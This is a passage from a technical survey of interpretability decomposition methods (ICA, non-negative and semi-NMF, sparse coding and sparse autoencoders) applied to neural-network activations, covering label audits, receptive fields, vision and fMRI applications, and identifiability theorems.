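To test whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 converged components from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They labelled only the side of each component, positive or negative, that had the strongest code. An expert read the examples with the strongest codes, proposed a label, and then tested it by writing new sentences, some that should activate the component and some that should not.

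Of the 150 components, 142 received a label. The experts had high confidence in 127 labels, medium in 8 and low in 7. The number of high-confidence labels was similar across the models, with 44 for GPT-2 Small, 43 for Gemma and 40 for Qwen. The largest group, 54 components, responded mainly to particular words. Others responded to short phrases, initial letters, types of sentence or the subject of a whole document.

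The test sentences make some of the labels quite convincing. One GPT-2 component, labelled "After", had a code of −22.4 on the word "after" in a sentence about playing outside after homework. Replacing "after" with "when" changed the code to −1.0. A component for video-game language had a code of 21.5 in a sentence giving advice about fighting a dragon, and 0.2 in a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

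A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new test sentences and scored each from 0 to 10. The expert fully supported 121 labels and partly supported the other 6, and gave 112 a score of at least 8. The check was not blind, because the second expert could see the original labels and was looking for ways to improve them. The results are good evidence that the labels describe something about when the components are active, but weaker evidence that another person would have chosen the same labels independently.

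In their audit, Liu and Han did not label random directions or SAE latents in the same way, so we cannot tell whether 142 out of 150 is better than either would achieve. They did examine a few public labels for SAE latents close to ICA components and found some that were too narrow or incomplete, but this sample is too small and selective for a comparison.

Liu and Han used random directions only as a baseline for kurtosis. In each layer, they projected the normalised activations onto 32,768 random directions, onto the atoms of a public SAE and onto ICA's reading directions. The random projections were close to Gaussian, the SAE atoms had higher kurtosis and the ICA directions had the highest. The comparison's design partly explains why ICA ranked above the SAE. ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions, and Liu and Han read activations with the SAE's atoms instead of its encoder. In the earlier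 example, projecting onto the "cat" atom gives "cat" plus half of "car", a mixture with only 68% of the excess kurtosis of "cat" alone.

Even so, the audit suggests that a control using random directions might have found them hard to label. Six of the eight components that nobody could label had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, while every high-confidence component had at least 1.2 and most had far more. Nearly Gaussian components were thus hard to label, and most random directions are nearly Gaussian.

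### Effective receptive field

Some components depend on a single word and others on a long stretch of text. Liu and Han measure this with the effective receptive field, the number of tokens of context needed to activate a component. For each component, they collect the examples with the strongest codes, typically about 20. They run the model on only the last token of each example, then the last two, and so on up to 11. They stop when the component is among the 15 strongest at the final token and has its original sign. The component's effective receptive field is the average number of tokens this takes across the examples.

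In the early layers, most components depend only on the token itself. Later layers have more components that depend on context, but they still have many single-token ones. The components that depend on the most context are often most common in the middle layers.

Context can also make a component easy to misread. Liu and Han gave GPT-2 Small a story that uses the word "bank" four times, twice for a financial bank and twice for a riverbank. At the last "bank", which means a riverbank, several of the strongest components in the later layers concerned finance. GPT-2 Small processes text from left to right, and the story had just described a bank with counters, accounts and vaults. The words that mention the river came after the last "bank", so the finance components could be mistaken for errors.

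Components with higher kurtosis tend to have smaller receptive fields, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. The "After" component has an excess kurtosis of 298 and a receptive field of one token. A Gemma component that refers back to one of two recently mentioned alternatives has an excess kurtosis of 9.8 and an average receptive field of 8.6 tokens. There are exceptions, such as a Gemma component for citation markers that has an excess kurtosis of 94 and a receptive field of 7.5 tokens.

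Liu and Han use this to explain an earlier finding that SAE latents with high kurtosis are easier to interpret. If a component depends on one word, its strongest examples all contain that word, so the pattern is obvious. In their audit, seven of the eight components without a label needed at least 4.6 tokens of context, which fits this explanation. Ease of labelling may therefore depend as much on how little context a component needs as on whether it matches a feature of the network. A feature that depends on a whole paragraph could be just as real, but its examples would be harder to explain and its distribution would probably be more Gaussian.

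## Non-negative matrix factorisation and its signed variant

ICA allows codes and atoms of either sign and constrains how the codes are distributed. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) makes no assumption about distributions but requires both codes and atoms to be non-negative, so a component can add to an activation but never subtract from it. NMF therefore cannot represent the negative activations found in some layers of a neural network. Semi-NMF is a variant for these layers that requires only the codes to be non-negative.

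### The objective and one round of updates

NMF looks for codes Z and atoms D that

minimise ‖X − ZD‖² subject to Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

where the inequalities apply to every entry. The number of atoms m is usually smaller than both the number of activations and the number of neurons. With the atoms fixed, finding the codes is a convex problem, and so is finding the atoms with the codes fixed. The joint problem isn't convex, so an algorithm can realistically aim only for a local minimum.

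Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, introduced the best-known method. It alternates between two rules:

Z ← Z ⊙ (XDᵀ) / (ZDDᵀ)

D ← D ⊙ (ZᵀX) / (ZᵀZD)

Here ⊙ and / denote entry-by-entry multiplication and division. In the rule for the codes, the numerator is the overlap of each atom with the activation, and the denominator is its overlap with the current reconstruction. A code grows if its atom overlaps more with the activation than with the reconstruction, and shrinks if it overlaps less. The rules only multiply non-negative numbers by non-negative factors, so no entry can become negative. Lee and Seung showed that the rules are gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry, and proved that neither rule can increase the error.

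For example, take the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) again. Start with the atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2) and set all four codes to 1. Both reconstructions are then (3, 3), and the total squared error is 8. One round goes as follows:

- **Codes.** The activation (3, 1) overlaps with the atoms by 7 and 5, while its reconstruction overlaps with each by 9. Its codes become 7/9 = 0.78 and 5/9 = 0.56. By symmetry, the codes for (1, 3) become 0.56 and 0.78. The error falls to 3.16.
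- **Atoms.** The rule multiplies the entries of (2, 1) by 1.07 and 0.93, which gives (2.15, 0.93). The other atom becomes (0.93, 2.15), and the error falls to 3.00.

Further rounds move the atoms apart until the error is almost zero. By then, each atom is about six times as large on one neuron as on the other.

### Why a ban on subtraction tends to give parts

If a neuron is zero on some input, an exact reconstruction of that activation vector cannot use any atom that includes the neuron, because no other atom could cancel its contribution. An atom useful for many inputs can therefore include only neurons active on all of them. This favours atoms made of a few neurons that are active together, with each activation vector a sum of several such atoms.

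Lee and Seung had earlier demonstrated the effect on 2,429 small photographs of faces, with pixels in place of neurons. The 49 atoms that NMF returned looked like mouths, noses and other parts of a face, in several versions and positions. PCA returned distorted whole faces, which it combined by adding some and subtracting others. ICA also returned whole faces when it made the codes independent, which Lee and Seung attributed to parts of a face tending to occur together. The photographs were the same for all three methods, so the differences came from the constraints.

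The argument that NMF finds parts depends on the data containing many zeros. When every neuron is active on every input, the non-negativity constraint may have little effect. In the introductory table for (3, 1) and (1, 3), NMF rules out the middle row because the contrast (1, −1) has a negative entry. It allows both the top row, where the atoms are single neurons, and the bottom row, where each atom is a complete activation. Lee and Seung did not expect non-negativity alone to find parts in every dataset, and said it might fail on pictures of objects from very different viewpoints.

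### Activations that qualify

Exact NMF requires non-negative data. Activations recorded just after a ReLU meet this requirement. Many image classifiers have ReLU layers, and their activations are zero often enough for the constraint to matter.

NMF cannot be applied directly to the residual stream of a transformer, because its entries can be negative. Its coordinates are also arbitrary, since it can be rotated without changing what the model computes. Rotation does change which vectors have only non-negative entries, so a sign constraint would depend on the choice of coordinates.

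Transformer neurons often fail the non-negativity requirement too. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that returns values as low as −0.17. Llama and Gemma multiply each neuron's output by another signal, and the result can be strongly negative.

Researchers can make such data non-negative, but Barez and colleagues warn that the preprocessing may distort the structure of the activation space. Clipping, which sets negative entries to zero, discards information, since (2, −3) and (2, 0) both become (2, 0). It also breaks the additive structure that NMF is meant to find. Suppose a network represents two features as (1, 1) and (1, −1). An activation containing both is (2, 0), which clipping leaves unchanged. But clipping the features separately gives (1, 1) and (1, 0), which sum to (2, 1).

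*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which examines how deliberately altered images change the concepts inside image classifiers, describes applying NMF to clipped activations and PCA to centred ones. Because the two methods receive differently prepared data, some of any disagreement between their components may come from the preparation.

Shifting adds a constant to each neuron's activations so that its lowest value becomes zero. This loses no information but weakens the non-negativity constraint. If a neuron usually stays near 0 but once reaches −3, its usual value after the shift is about 3. Zero then marks the neuron's lowest value rather than inactivity. Few entries are near zero, so little prevents atoms from covering many neurons at once. The decomposition must also reconstruct the added constant in every activation, which uses capacity on something the network does not represent.

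### Use in vision models

Interpretability researchers used NMF most before sparse autoencoders became common, mainly on image classifiers. Chris Olah and colleagues applied it to the classifier GoogLeNet in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). A layer of such a network runs the same detectors, called channels, at every position in the image, producing a three-dimensional block of numbers. Olah and colleagues flattened the block into a matrix with one row per position and one column per channel, then factorised it. Each component consisted of a group of channels and a map of where in the image the group was active.

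Olah and colleagues wanted to reduce tens of thousands of numbers to a few groups that a person could inspect. They fitted new groups for each image and advised against reusing them on other images, so the groups described a single activation pattern and were not candidates for lasting features of the network. They reported, from their experience with the method rather than from measurement, that the groups represented the activations less efficiently than unconstrained groups would but seemed more independent and meaningful.

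*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) extended the approach to sets of images. When the rows come from several images, one component can be active on the same kind of object part in all of them, and the method matched heads to heads and torsos to torsos without labels. *Segmentation by Factorization* (2024) applied the procedure to medical images of tissue and assigned each position to the component with the largest code there. This assignment divides an image into regions, but it discards the overlap between components that distinguishes NMF from clustering.

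Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) introduced CRAFT, a method that added an estimate of how much each component mattered to the classifier's decision. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), the motivation was that heat maps of important pixels had proved of little use to people in complex cases, perhaps because they show which parts of an image influence a network but not what it detects there. In one example, the classifier ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential components were active on the ground and on the astronaut's trousers. The researchers called them "dirt" and "ski pants", since the training pictures of shovels often show dirt, or people clearing snow in such clothes. The explanation is plausible, but people chose the names by looking at example images, and other names might fit the same images.

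### Semi-NMF

*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced semi-NMF, which does not need non-negative data. It minimises the same squared error as NMF but requires only Z ≥ 0, so the atoms can have entries of either sign.

They motivated it as a relaxation of k-means clustering. In k-means, the atoms are the cluster averages, which can have negative entries, and each activation uses only one atom, with a code of 1. Allowing the codes to take any non-negative value lets an activation belong to several clusters in different amounts, which generally improves the reconstruction.

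The algorithm also starts from k-means. It adds 0.2 to every code, because a multiplicative rule could never change a code of exactly zero. It then alternates between two steps:

1. With the codes fixed, it sets the atoms to D = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX, the ordinary least-squares solution. No other atoms would give a lower error for those codes.
2. With the atoms fixed, it multiplies every code by the corresponding entry of √(([XDᵀ]₊ + Z[DDᵀ]₋) / ([XDᵀ]₋ + Z[DDᵀ]₊)), where [A]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix A, and [A]₋ keeps the sizes of the negative ones.

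Splitting the matrices in this way keeps the numerator and denominator non-negative even when the data are not. If no entries are negative, the multiplier is the square root of Lee and Seung's, so the codes move in the same direction but by less. Ding and colleagues proved that neither step can increase the error.

They illustrated the method on seven data points with five coordinates each. With two atoms, semi-NMF had a residual of 0.27944, against 0.27940 for a singular value decomposition, the lowest possible. The constraint barely reduced accuracy, but the semi-NMF atoms clearly differed from those of the singular value decomposition. They also differed substantially from the k-means averages, even though the semi-NMF codes sorted the points into the same two clusters as k-means.

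Semi-NMF also gives less reason to expect the atoms to represent parts. Non-negative codes prevent the method from subtracting an atom, but signed atoms can still cancel each other. For example, adding (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives (2, 0), so an atom can be active even when a neuron it includes is at zero. If semi-NMF does return parts, that must be due to the data or a further constraint.

### Groups of neurons in language models

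Zeyu Yun and colleagues had used a similar approach on transformers by 2021. According to Barez and colleagues, Yun's team factorised the hidden states of BERT, an early Google language model, with non-negative codes and signed atoms. Yun's team called the work dictionary learning, so the boundary between the two families is not sharp.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to a different part of the model, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP in each transformer layer expands its input into many neurons and applies a nonlinearity. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the MLP adds the sum of these vectors, weighted by the neurons' activations, to the residual stream. Shafran and colleagues recorded the activations between the nonlinearity and the output, where individual neurons are natural units.

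Their data matrix has one row per token and one column per neuron. To build it, they sampled 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues and labels SAE latents, and had a language model write ten sentences for each. These 200 sentences probably contain only a few thousand tokens, whereas an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so a component could easily reflect a peculiarity of the sample. The choice of concepts also favours agreement with SAEs, because SAE latents had already been labelled with these concepts.

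They fitted 100, 200, 300 or 400 components to layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. At every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each component by absolute value (1% for Llama and Gemma, 5% for GPT-2) and set the rest to zero. This leaves about 140 neurons per component in Llama, 90 in Gemma and 150 in GPT-2. The step limits how many neurons make up a component, whereas an SAE's sparsity limits how many components are active on a token. Because deleting entries can make the fit worse, the error is no longer guaranteed never to rise.

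Each component can then be examined in three ways:

- **Neurons.** The atom is a short list of neurons with weights.
- **Output.** Adding up those neurons' output vectors with the same weights gives the direction that the component writes to the residual stream.
- **Tokens.** The column of codes shows which tokens in the dataset the component helps to reconstruct.

In Llama, for example, one component had its largest codes on forms of the word "resonate", and another on phrases about establishing or implementing something, such as "the police enacted curfews". The components steered the models' output better than SAE latents did.

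The groups overlap. In a dataset of sentences about time, the atoms for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues tested this division by amplifying neurons in GPT-2 Large and measuring the change in each day's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Amplifying the shared neurons raised all seven logits by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. This is good evidence that the model uses these neurons roughly as the atoms suggest. It also gives a concrete reason why a single neuron can respond to several things.

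Their evidence for a wider hierarchy is weaker. They applied semi-NMF again, this time to the atoms, which groups specific components under more general "parents". In Llama, parents promoted 46% of the tokens that their children promoted most, against 5% for randomly chosen components. Shafran and colleagues concluded that the hierarchy is a property of the model, not an artefact of the method. But the second factorisation reconstructs each child's atom as a sum of parents' atoms, so a parent and its child share neurons by construction. This causes some overlap in their effects, which the comparison with random components does not control for.

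### Size, starting point and cost

In both versions of NMF, the user must choose the number of components. When Shafran and colleagues used more components, they were usually easier to tell apart on new text, but at layer 12 of Gemma the scores fell as the number rose. Changing the number can also change every component in NMF, whereas PCA keeps its earlier components when more are added. The user must choose the sparsity level too. Shafran and colleagues describe 1% as the best setting, but on their test of whether components respond to the right concepts in Llama, 10% scored higher at four of the six layers. The differences were small compared with the variation between components.

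The result also depends on the starting point. In the two-neuron example, atoms that start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would stay on the axes, because the updates cannot change a zero. The error would be zero, as it is for the six-to-one atoms. Shafran and colleagues compared random starting values with starts based on k-means and on a singular value decomposition, and found similar average scores. The k-means start was the fastest on average, taking 1,484 iterations compared with 3,325 for random values. The three starts may still have led to different components, since different sets of components can be equally easy to interpret.

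Learning a large dictionary takes a lot of time and memory. Each round multiplies the full data matrix by all the atoms, and the algorithm stores a code for every combination of activation and atom. With a million tokens and 32,000 atoms, the size of a small Llama Scope dictionary, that would be 32 billion codes, or 128 gigabytes at four bytes each. An SAE avoids this because it trains on small batches and recomputes codes when needed. Semi-NMF has no encoder, so finding the codes of a new activation requires solving another optimisation problem.

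Shafran and colleagues used at most 400 components in their main tests, in a space of 14,336 dimensions, so their dictionaries are far from overcomplete. They left larger dictionaries to future work. If a layer represents thousands of features, a semi-NMF dictionary of this size must leave most of them out or combine several into one component.

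## How the three objectives are related

Dictionary learning, ICA and NMF all factorise X into ZD and differ mainly in what they require of the atoms and codes. The table also includes PCA and k-means, which are limiting cases, and reconstruction ICA, a hybrid of ICA and an autoencoder. Here d is the number of dimensions of an activation.

| Method | Atoms | Codes | Number of components | How it computes codes |
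|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | perpendicular | uncorrelated | at most d | linear map |
| K-means | cluster averages | a single 1, the rest 0 | any | nearest atom |
| ICA | perpendicular after whitening | as independent as possible, either sign | at most d | linear map |
| Reconstruction ICA | same weights as the encoder | small absolute values, either sign | any | linear map |
| NMF | non-negative | non-negative | usually below d | iterative optimisation |
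| Semi-NMF | either sign | non-negative | usually below d | iterative optimisation |
| Sparse coding | length one | few non-zero, or small absolute values | any, often above d | search for each activation |
| SAE | usually length one | few active, usually non-negative | usually far above d | linear map, then a sparsifier |

K-means is sparse coding in which each activation has one active atom with a fixed coefficient. PCA is a limiting case of ICA because it removes correlations but leaves the remaining rotation undetermined.

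### Sparse coding as a form of ICA

The link between sparse coding and ICA is easiest to see in terms of probability. Suppose that each activation is x = zD plus Gaussian noise of variance s², and that the codes are independent, each with a probability density proportional to exp(−α|z|). This is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. By Bayes' rule, the most probable codes for a given activation and dictionary are those that minimise

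‖x − zD‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|, with λ = 2s²α

This is the L1 version of sparse coding. The squared error comes from the assumption about noise, and the penalty comes from the assumption about the codes. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) also describes this correspondence. The L1 penalty can therefore be read as an assumption that the codes are independent and heavy-tailed, even if the analyst used it only to keep the number of active codes small.

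Now remove the noise and use exactly d atoms. There is no longer any need to search for codes, because z = xW with W = D⁻¹. The log-likelihood of an activation is, up to a constant,

log|det W| − α Σ_j |x·w_j|

where w_j is the j-th column of W, the reading direction of component j. The determinant term rules out the trivial solution W = 0, which would make every code zero. Choosing W to maximise the average of this expression is maximum-likelihood ICA for Laplace-distributed codes. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, gave sparse coding this probabilistic interpretation and used it to connect the method to Infomax, an ICA algorithm that Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski had published the year before.

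If the data are white and the atoms perpendicular, the determinant is 1 in absolute value, and ICA amounts to finding the rotation that minimises the codes' average absolute value. For example, suppose two independent codes are each zero 90% of the time and otherwise 3.16 or −3.16 with equal probability, so each has a variance of 1. Their average absolute value is 0.32. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises it to 0.42 and halves the excess kurtosis, from 7 to 3.5. Sparse coding and ICA would therefore both recover the original axes. For Gaussian codes, the average is 0.80 under every rotation, so neither method could identify the original axes.

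FastICA's function log cosh u is a smooth version of |u|, so on heavy-tailed data its objective is nearly the same as that of an L1 penalty. But FastICA searches for any departure from a Gaussian, including a flatter distribution, whereas the L1 penalty always favours heavy tails.

The equivalence fails when there are more atoms than dimensions, as in most SAEs. Many sets of codes then fit the same activation, and no linear map can select the sparsest one every time. *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021) attributes differences between overcomplete ICA and non-negative sparse coding to how the codes are computed, which is linear in ICA but not in sparse coding. It also cites a finding by Livezey and colleagues that overcomplete ICA tends to learn redundant atoms.

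### Reconstruction ICA

In 2011, Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, proposed a version of ICA that allows more than d components. Reconstruction ICA replaces the requirement of perpendicular directions with a penalty for poor reconstruction. In its simplest form, it minimises the average of

‖x − xWWᵀ‖² + λ Σ_j |x·w_j|

If W is square with perpendicular columns of length one, the first term is zero and the second is the ICA objective for white data. The formula also describes a linear autoencoder with tied weights, in which the codes are xW and the decoder uses the transpose of W. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Approach Toward Stacked Convolutional Independent Component Analysis* (2014) describes reconstruction ICA this way. Giving the decoder its own weights and adding offsets and a ReLU turns this autoencoder into a ReLU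 SAE with an L1 penalty.

These changes can alter which atoms have the largest codes. In the earlier example, an SAE with three atoms A, B and C, 120 degrees apart, gave the activation A + B codes of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Reconstruction ICA with the same three directions, scaled by 0.82, would reconstruct every activation perfectly, but its codes for A + B would be 0.41, 0.41 and −0.82. The largest in magnitude would belong to C, the one atom that is not in the activation, because the method has no nonlinear step to set C's code to zero.

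Tying the weights also restricts what the method can learn. *σ-PCA* (2023) argues that it pushes the columns of W towards being perpendicular, so the method learns a rotation, whereas general ICA can learn any linear transformation. If "cat" and "car" are 60 degrees apart in unwhitened data and there are only two components, reconstruction ICA cannot use those directions as its atoms without a reconstruction error, although Le and colleagues presented its ability to work on unwhitened data as an advantage.

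### Semi-NMF and the ReLU autoencoder

The connection between semi-NMF and SAEs is more direct. Adding an L1 penalty to semi-NMF and fixing the atoms' length at one gives the problem

minimise ‖X − ZD‖² + λ Σ_ij Z_ij subject to Z ≥ 0

Apart from the decoder's offset, this is the loss of a ReLU SAE. The only other difference is that every code is a free variable in semi-NMF, while the SAE's codes must have the form max(0, XW + c). Any codes the encoder can produce are also available to semi-NMF, so its minimum loss is never higher than the SAE's. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats the SAE as a fast approximation to sparse coding.

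For the activation A + B, the SAE in the example had a loss of 0.35. With the same atoms and penalty, the best non-negative codes are 0.9, 0.9 and 0, for a loss of 0.19. Shrinkage keeps even these codes below 1, and the SAE's additional loss of 0.16 is the amortisation gap.

In practice, the two methods differ more than these equations suggest. Shafran and colleagues put no penalty on the codes, limited the number of neurons in each atom instead, and used at most 400 components. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty either, and its closest classical counterpart is K-SVD restricted to non-negative codes.

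Without the penalty, NMF and semi-NMF do not assume heavy tails. In the probabilistic version, the non-negativity constraint treats all non-negative codes as equally likely. The codes often contain zeros anyway. *Decoding the Encoding of Functional Brain Networks* (Xie, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this sparsity, a side effect of non-negativity, from the sparsity that K-SVD and L1 methods enforce.

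### Edges in natural images

The best-known case of sparse coding and ICA giving similar results involves natural images. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to small patches of these images. The atoms looked like short edges, each with its own position, orientation and scale, and resembled the patterns to which simple cells in the visual cortex respond. In 1997, Bell and Sejnowski applied Infomax to natural images and also obtained edge-like patterns. Both results attracted attention because neither method was designed to find edges.

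The derivation above partly explains why the two methods agree. With as many atoms as dimensions and little noise, their objectives are almost the same. The agreement also depends on the structure of photographs. White Gaussian noise has no preferred rotation, so neither method would have consistently found edges in it.

The agreement was also looser than it looks in the pictures. *Contrastive Topographic Models* prints the two sets side by side, but the ICA set consists of filters, which are reading directions, and the sparse coding set consists of atoms, which are writing directions. These can differ considerably when neighbouring pixels are correlated. A photograph also contains edges at far more positions and angles than a complete dictionary has atoms, so two dictionaries can both consist of edges without sharing any. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field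 (1997) went on to study dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, where the equivalence with standard ICA no longer holds.

### Sparsity or independence in brain scans

If ICA and sparse coding are so closely related, ICA's successes might be due to sparsity rather than independence. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, made this argument about ICA applied to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow at thousands of points in the brain. Researchers often use ICA to split fMRI scans into maps of regions that are active together.

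They first tested Infomax and FastICA on artificial maps with two components, each active inside a rectangle on a 100 by 100 grid. The algorithms received two mixtures of these components. Moving one rectangle changed the overlap, and the components were exactly independent at one particular overlap. When the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the grid, both algorithms failed in one independent case but succeeded when the rectangles were moved apart, which made the components dependent. When the rectangles covered only 4% and 5%, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap. A more flexible ICA algorithm, which also learned the shape of each component's distribution, did better on the independent components than on the separated ones.

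An experiment in which three people watched two flashing checkerboard wedges gave a similar result. The researchers varied the wedges' overlap so that the two patterns of brain activity would be roughly independent in one condition. Independence made little difference to how well ICA recovered the patterns. Recovery usually improved when the analysis covered more of the brain, which made each active region a smaller share of the area analysed. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that researchers should design methods for sparsity directly. They also derived the L1 penalty from the distributions that Infomax and FastICA implicitly assume, using an argument much like the one above.

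Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the simulations had not separated sparsity from the shape of the distributions, because changing the size of a rectangle also changes the component's kurtosis. They generated new sources that were independent by construction, with the same distributions as one of the original set-ups, and added a fourth case with a very large active region. In the table, an error of 0 means perfect separation, and they counted anything below 0.1 as good.

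| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | Error of a more flexible ICA algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

FastICA failed when the kurtosis was close to zero, as expected, because the version in both studies used kurtosis to measure non-Gaussianity. It did best with the very large region, where the sources were least sparse by the original definition. The flexible algorithm separated the sources in all four cases, so independence can be enough to separate them if the algorithm suits their distributions.

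The reply refutes the claim that ICA needs small active regions, but the very large region is a weaker counterexample than it looks. ICA subtracts the mean, so a source that is active almost everywhere ends up near zero except at the few points where it is inactive, which makes it sparse. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. They did not repeat the checkerboard experiment, so the evidence from real brains still stands, although it comes from only three people. The two studies suggest that standard FastICA succeeds on heavy-tailed sources, whether they are described as sparse or non-Gaussian, and that independence matters more for algorithms that can adapt to other distributions.

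In a larger comparison, NMF performed worse than the other two families. Xie and colleagues decomposed 304 scans from 51 people and used the components' strengths over time to predict whether a person was watching a video, listening to audio or resting. With 20 components and a support vector machine, accuracy was 74% for L1 sparse coding, 70% for K-SVD, 67% for FastICA and 63% for two versions of NMF. With a random forest, the first three methods were within two points of each other and NMF stayed at 63%. Xie and colleagues suggest that NMF lost useful information by suppressing negative signals. Classification accuracy doesn't show whether the methods found the same components, but the gap between sparse coding and ICA was small and varied with the classifier, as one would expect from their similar objectives.

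### Shared assumptions

Dictionary learning and ICA both favour components whose codes are usually near zero and occasionally large, so they are not independent checks on each other. If the activations contain such a direction, both methods tend to find it, whether or not the network uses it. Both may miss a property that every input has to a varying degree, such as how formal a text is, if its amount is roughly Gaussian across inputs.

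This overlap also helps explain a result from language models. Liu and Han found that SAE atoms were much less Gaussian than random directions, although the SAEs had not been trained for this, and suggested that non-Gaussianity is a common signature of learned features. But a sparsity constraint already favours heavy-tailed codes, so the result could reflect the training objective as much as the network's features.

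All three families also assume that components add linearly. Klindt and colleagues give some evidence for this in a vision model. They added the model's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while adding the pixels themselves gave no such result. But addition cannot capture everything a network might represent. Klindt and colleagues point out that adding directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same total whether the triangle is blue or red, so a network that represents which colour belongs to which shape must represent more than this sum.

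## When each method has a single answer, with a worked example

The constraints of dictionary learning, ICA and NMF sometimes leave only one solution. An identifiability theorem, in the sense of *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017), assumes that some true atoms and codes generated the data and gives conditions under which any other solution must match them. The theorem applies to the best solution, which an algorithm may fail to find. The conditions are usually about the true atoms and codes, which nobody can inspect in a language model, so researchers can only judge how plausible the conditions are.

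### Independence and Gaussian codes

ICA has a single answer if the true codes are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and there are no more features than dimensions. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, trace this result to a 1994 paper by Comon.

ICA's uniqueness follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of independent quantities are themselves independent, every quantity that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. Suppose ICA returned two components whose codes each mixed the independent features "cat" and "car". ICA requires the two codes to be independent, so both features would have to be Gaussian. If at least one is not, the mixed solution is impossible.

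If two features are Gaussian, ICA can return mixtures of them, since any rotation of their whitened codes is also Gaussian and independent. ICA can still recover a single Gaussian feature, because once it has found all the other directions in the whitened space, only one perpendicular direction remains.

ICA needs the codes to be independent because it rejects wrong rotations by checking for independence. If the true codes depend on each other, ICA may reject the true solution too.

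The limit on the number of features is stricter for codes than for atoms. If no feature is Gaussian, the atoms are unique even when they outnumber the dimensions, as long as no two lie on the same line. Wang and Seigal proved that when exactly one feature is Gaussian, almost any set of at most d(d − 1)/2 atoms in d dimensions is still unique. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, that limit is 294,528. They also showed that uniqueness can fail in two dimensions. For the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the feature on the last atom is Gaussian, they constructed a second model with (1, 2) in place of (1, 1) that gives exactly the same distribution of data.

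When there are more features than dimensions, unique atoms still do not determine the codes, and FastICA cannot return that many atoms. Wang and Seigal instead used an algorithm that decomposes fourth-order statistics, and tested it on synthetic data, image patches and protein measurements. The method would be difficult to apply to a language model because a 768-dimensional layer has about 15 billion distinct fourth-order statistics.

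### Sparse codes and varied combinations

Sparse dictionary learning can have a single answer even when there are more atoms than dimensions and the features are not independent. In the simplest case, k = 1, every activation contains one feature, so the activations lie on lines through the origin. Each line gives an atom, and one example of each feature is enough to find its line.

With k = 2, each activation lies in the plane spanned by the two atoms it contains. Activations with "cat" and "car" fill one plane, activations with "cat" and "dog" fill another, and the planes meet in the line of the "cat" atom. If "cat" occurred only with "car", there would be no second plane to determine the direction of "cat" within the first. Dictionary learning therefore needs features to occur in varied combinations.

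Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general uniqueness result for dictionary learning. The atoms must satisfy the spark condition, which means that two different codes with at most k non-zero entries never produce the same activation or, equivalently, that any 2k atoms are linearly independent. Almost every dictionary satisfies this if 2k is no larger than d. The data must also cover the combinations of atoms. With k + 1 random activations for each possible set of k atoms, the dictionary and codes are unique with probability one.

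For 16 atoms and k = 3, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 activations suffice. For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are more than 10⁹⁶ combinations, and no dataset could include them all. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the answer may still be unique with less data.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied this theorem to TopK SAEs. They argue that training pushes one towards the theorem's conditions by fixing the number of active atoms, reducing the reconstruction error towards zero, and encouraging a "round-trip" property, in which decoding a sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code. They prove that this property implies the spark condition.

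An overcomplete SAE with the usual encoder cannot satisfy the round-trip property exactly if any two atoms can be active together, for essentially the same reason that it has an amortisation gap. Its atoms can still satisfy the spark condition, but the training objective does not ensure that they do.

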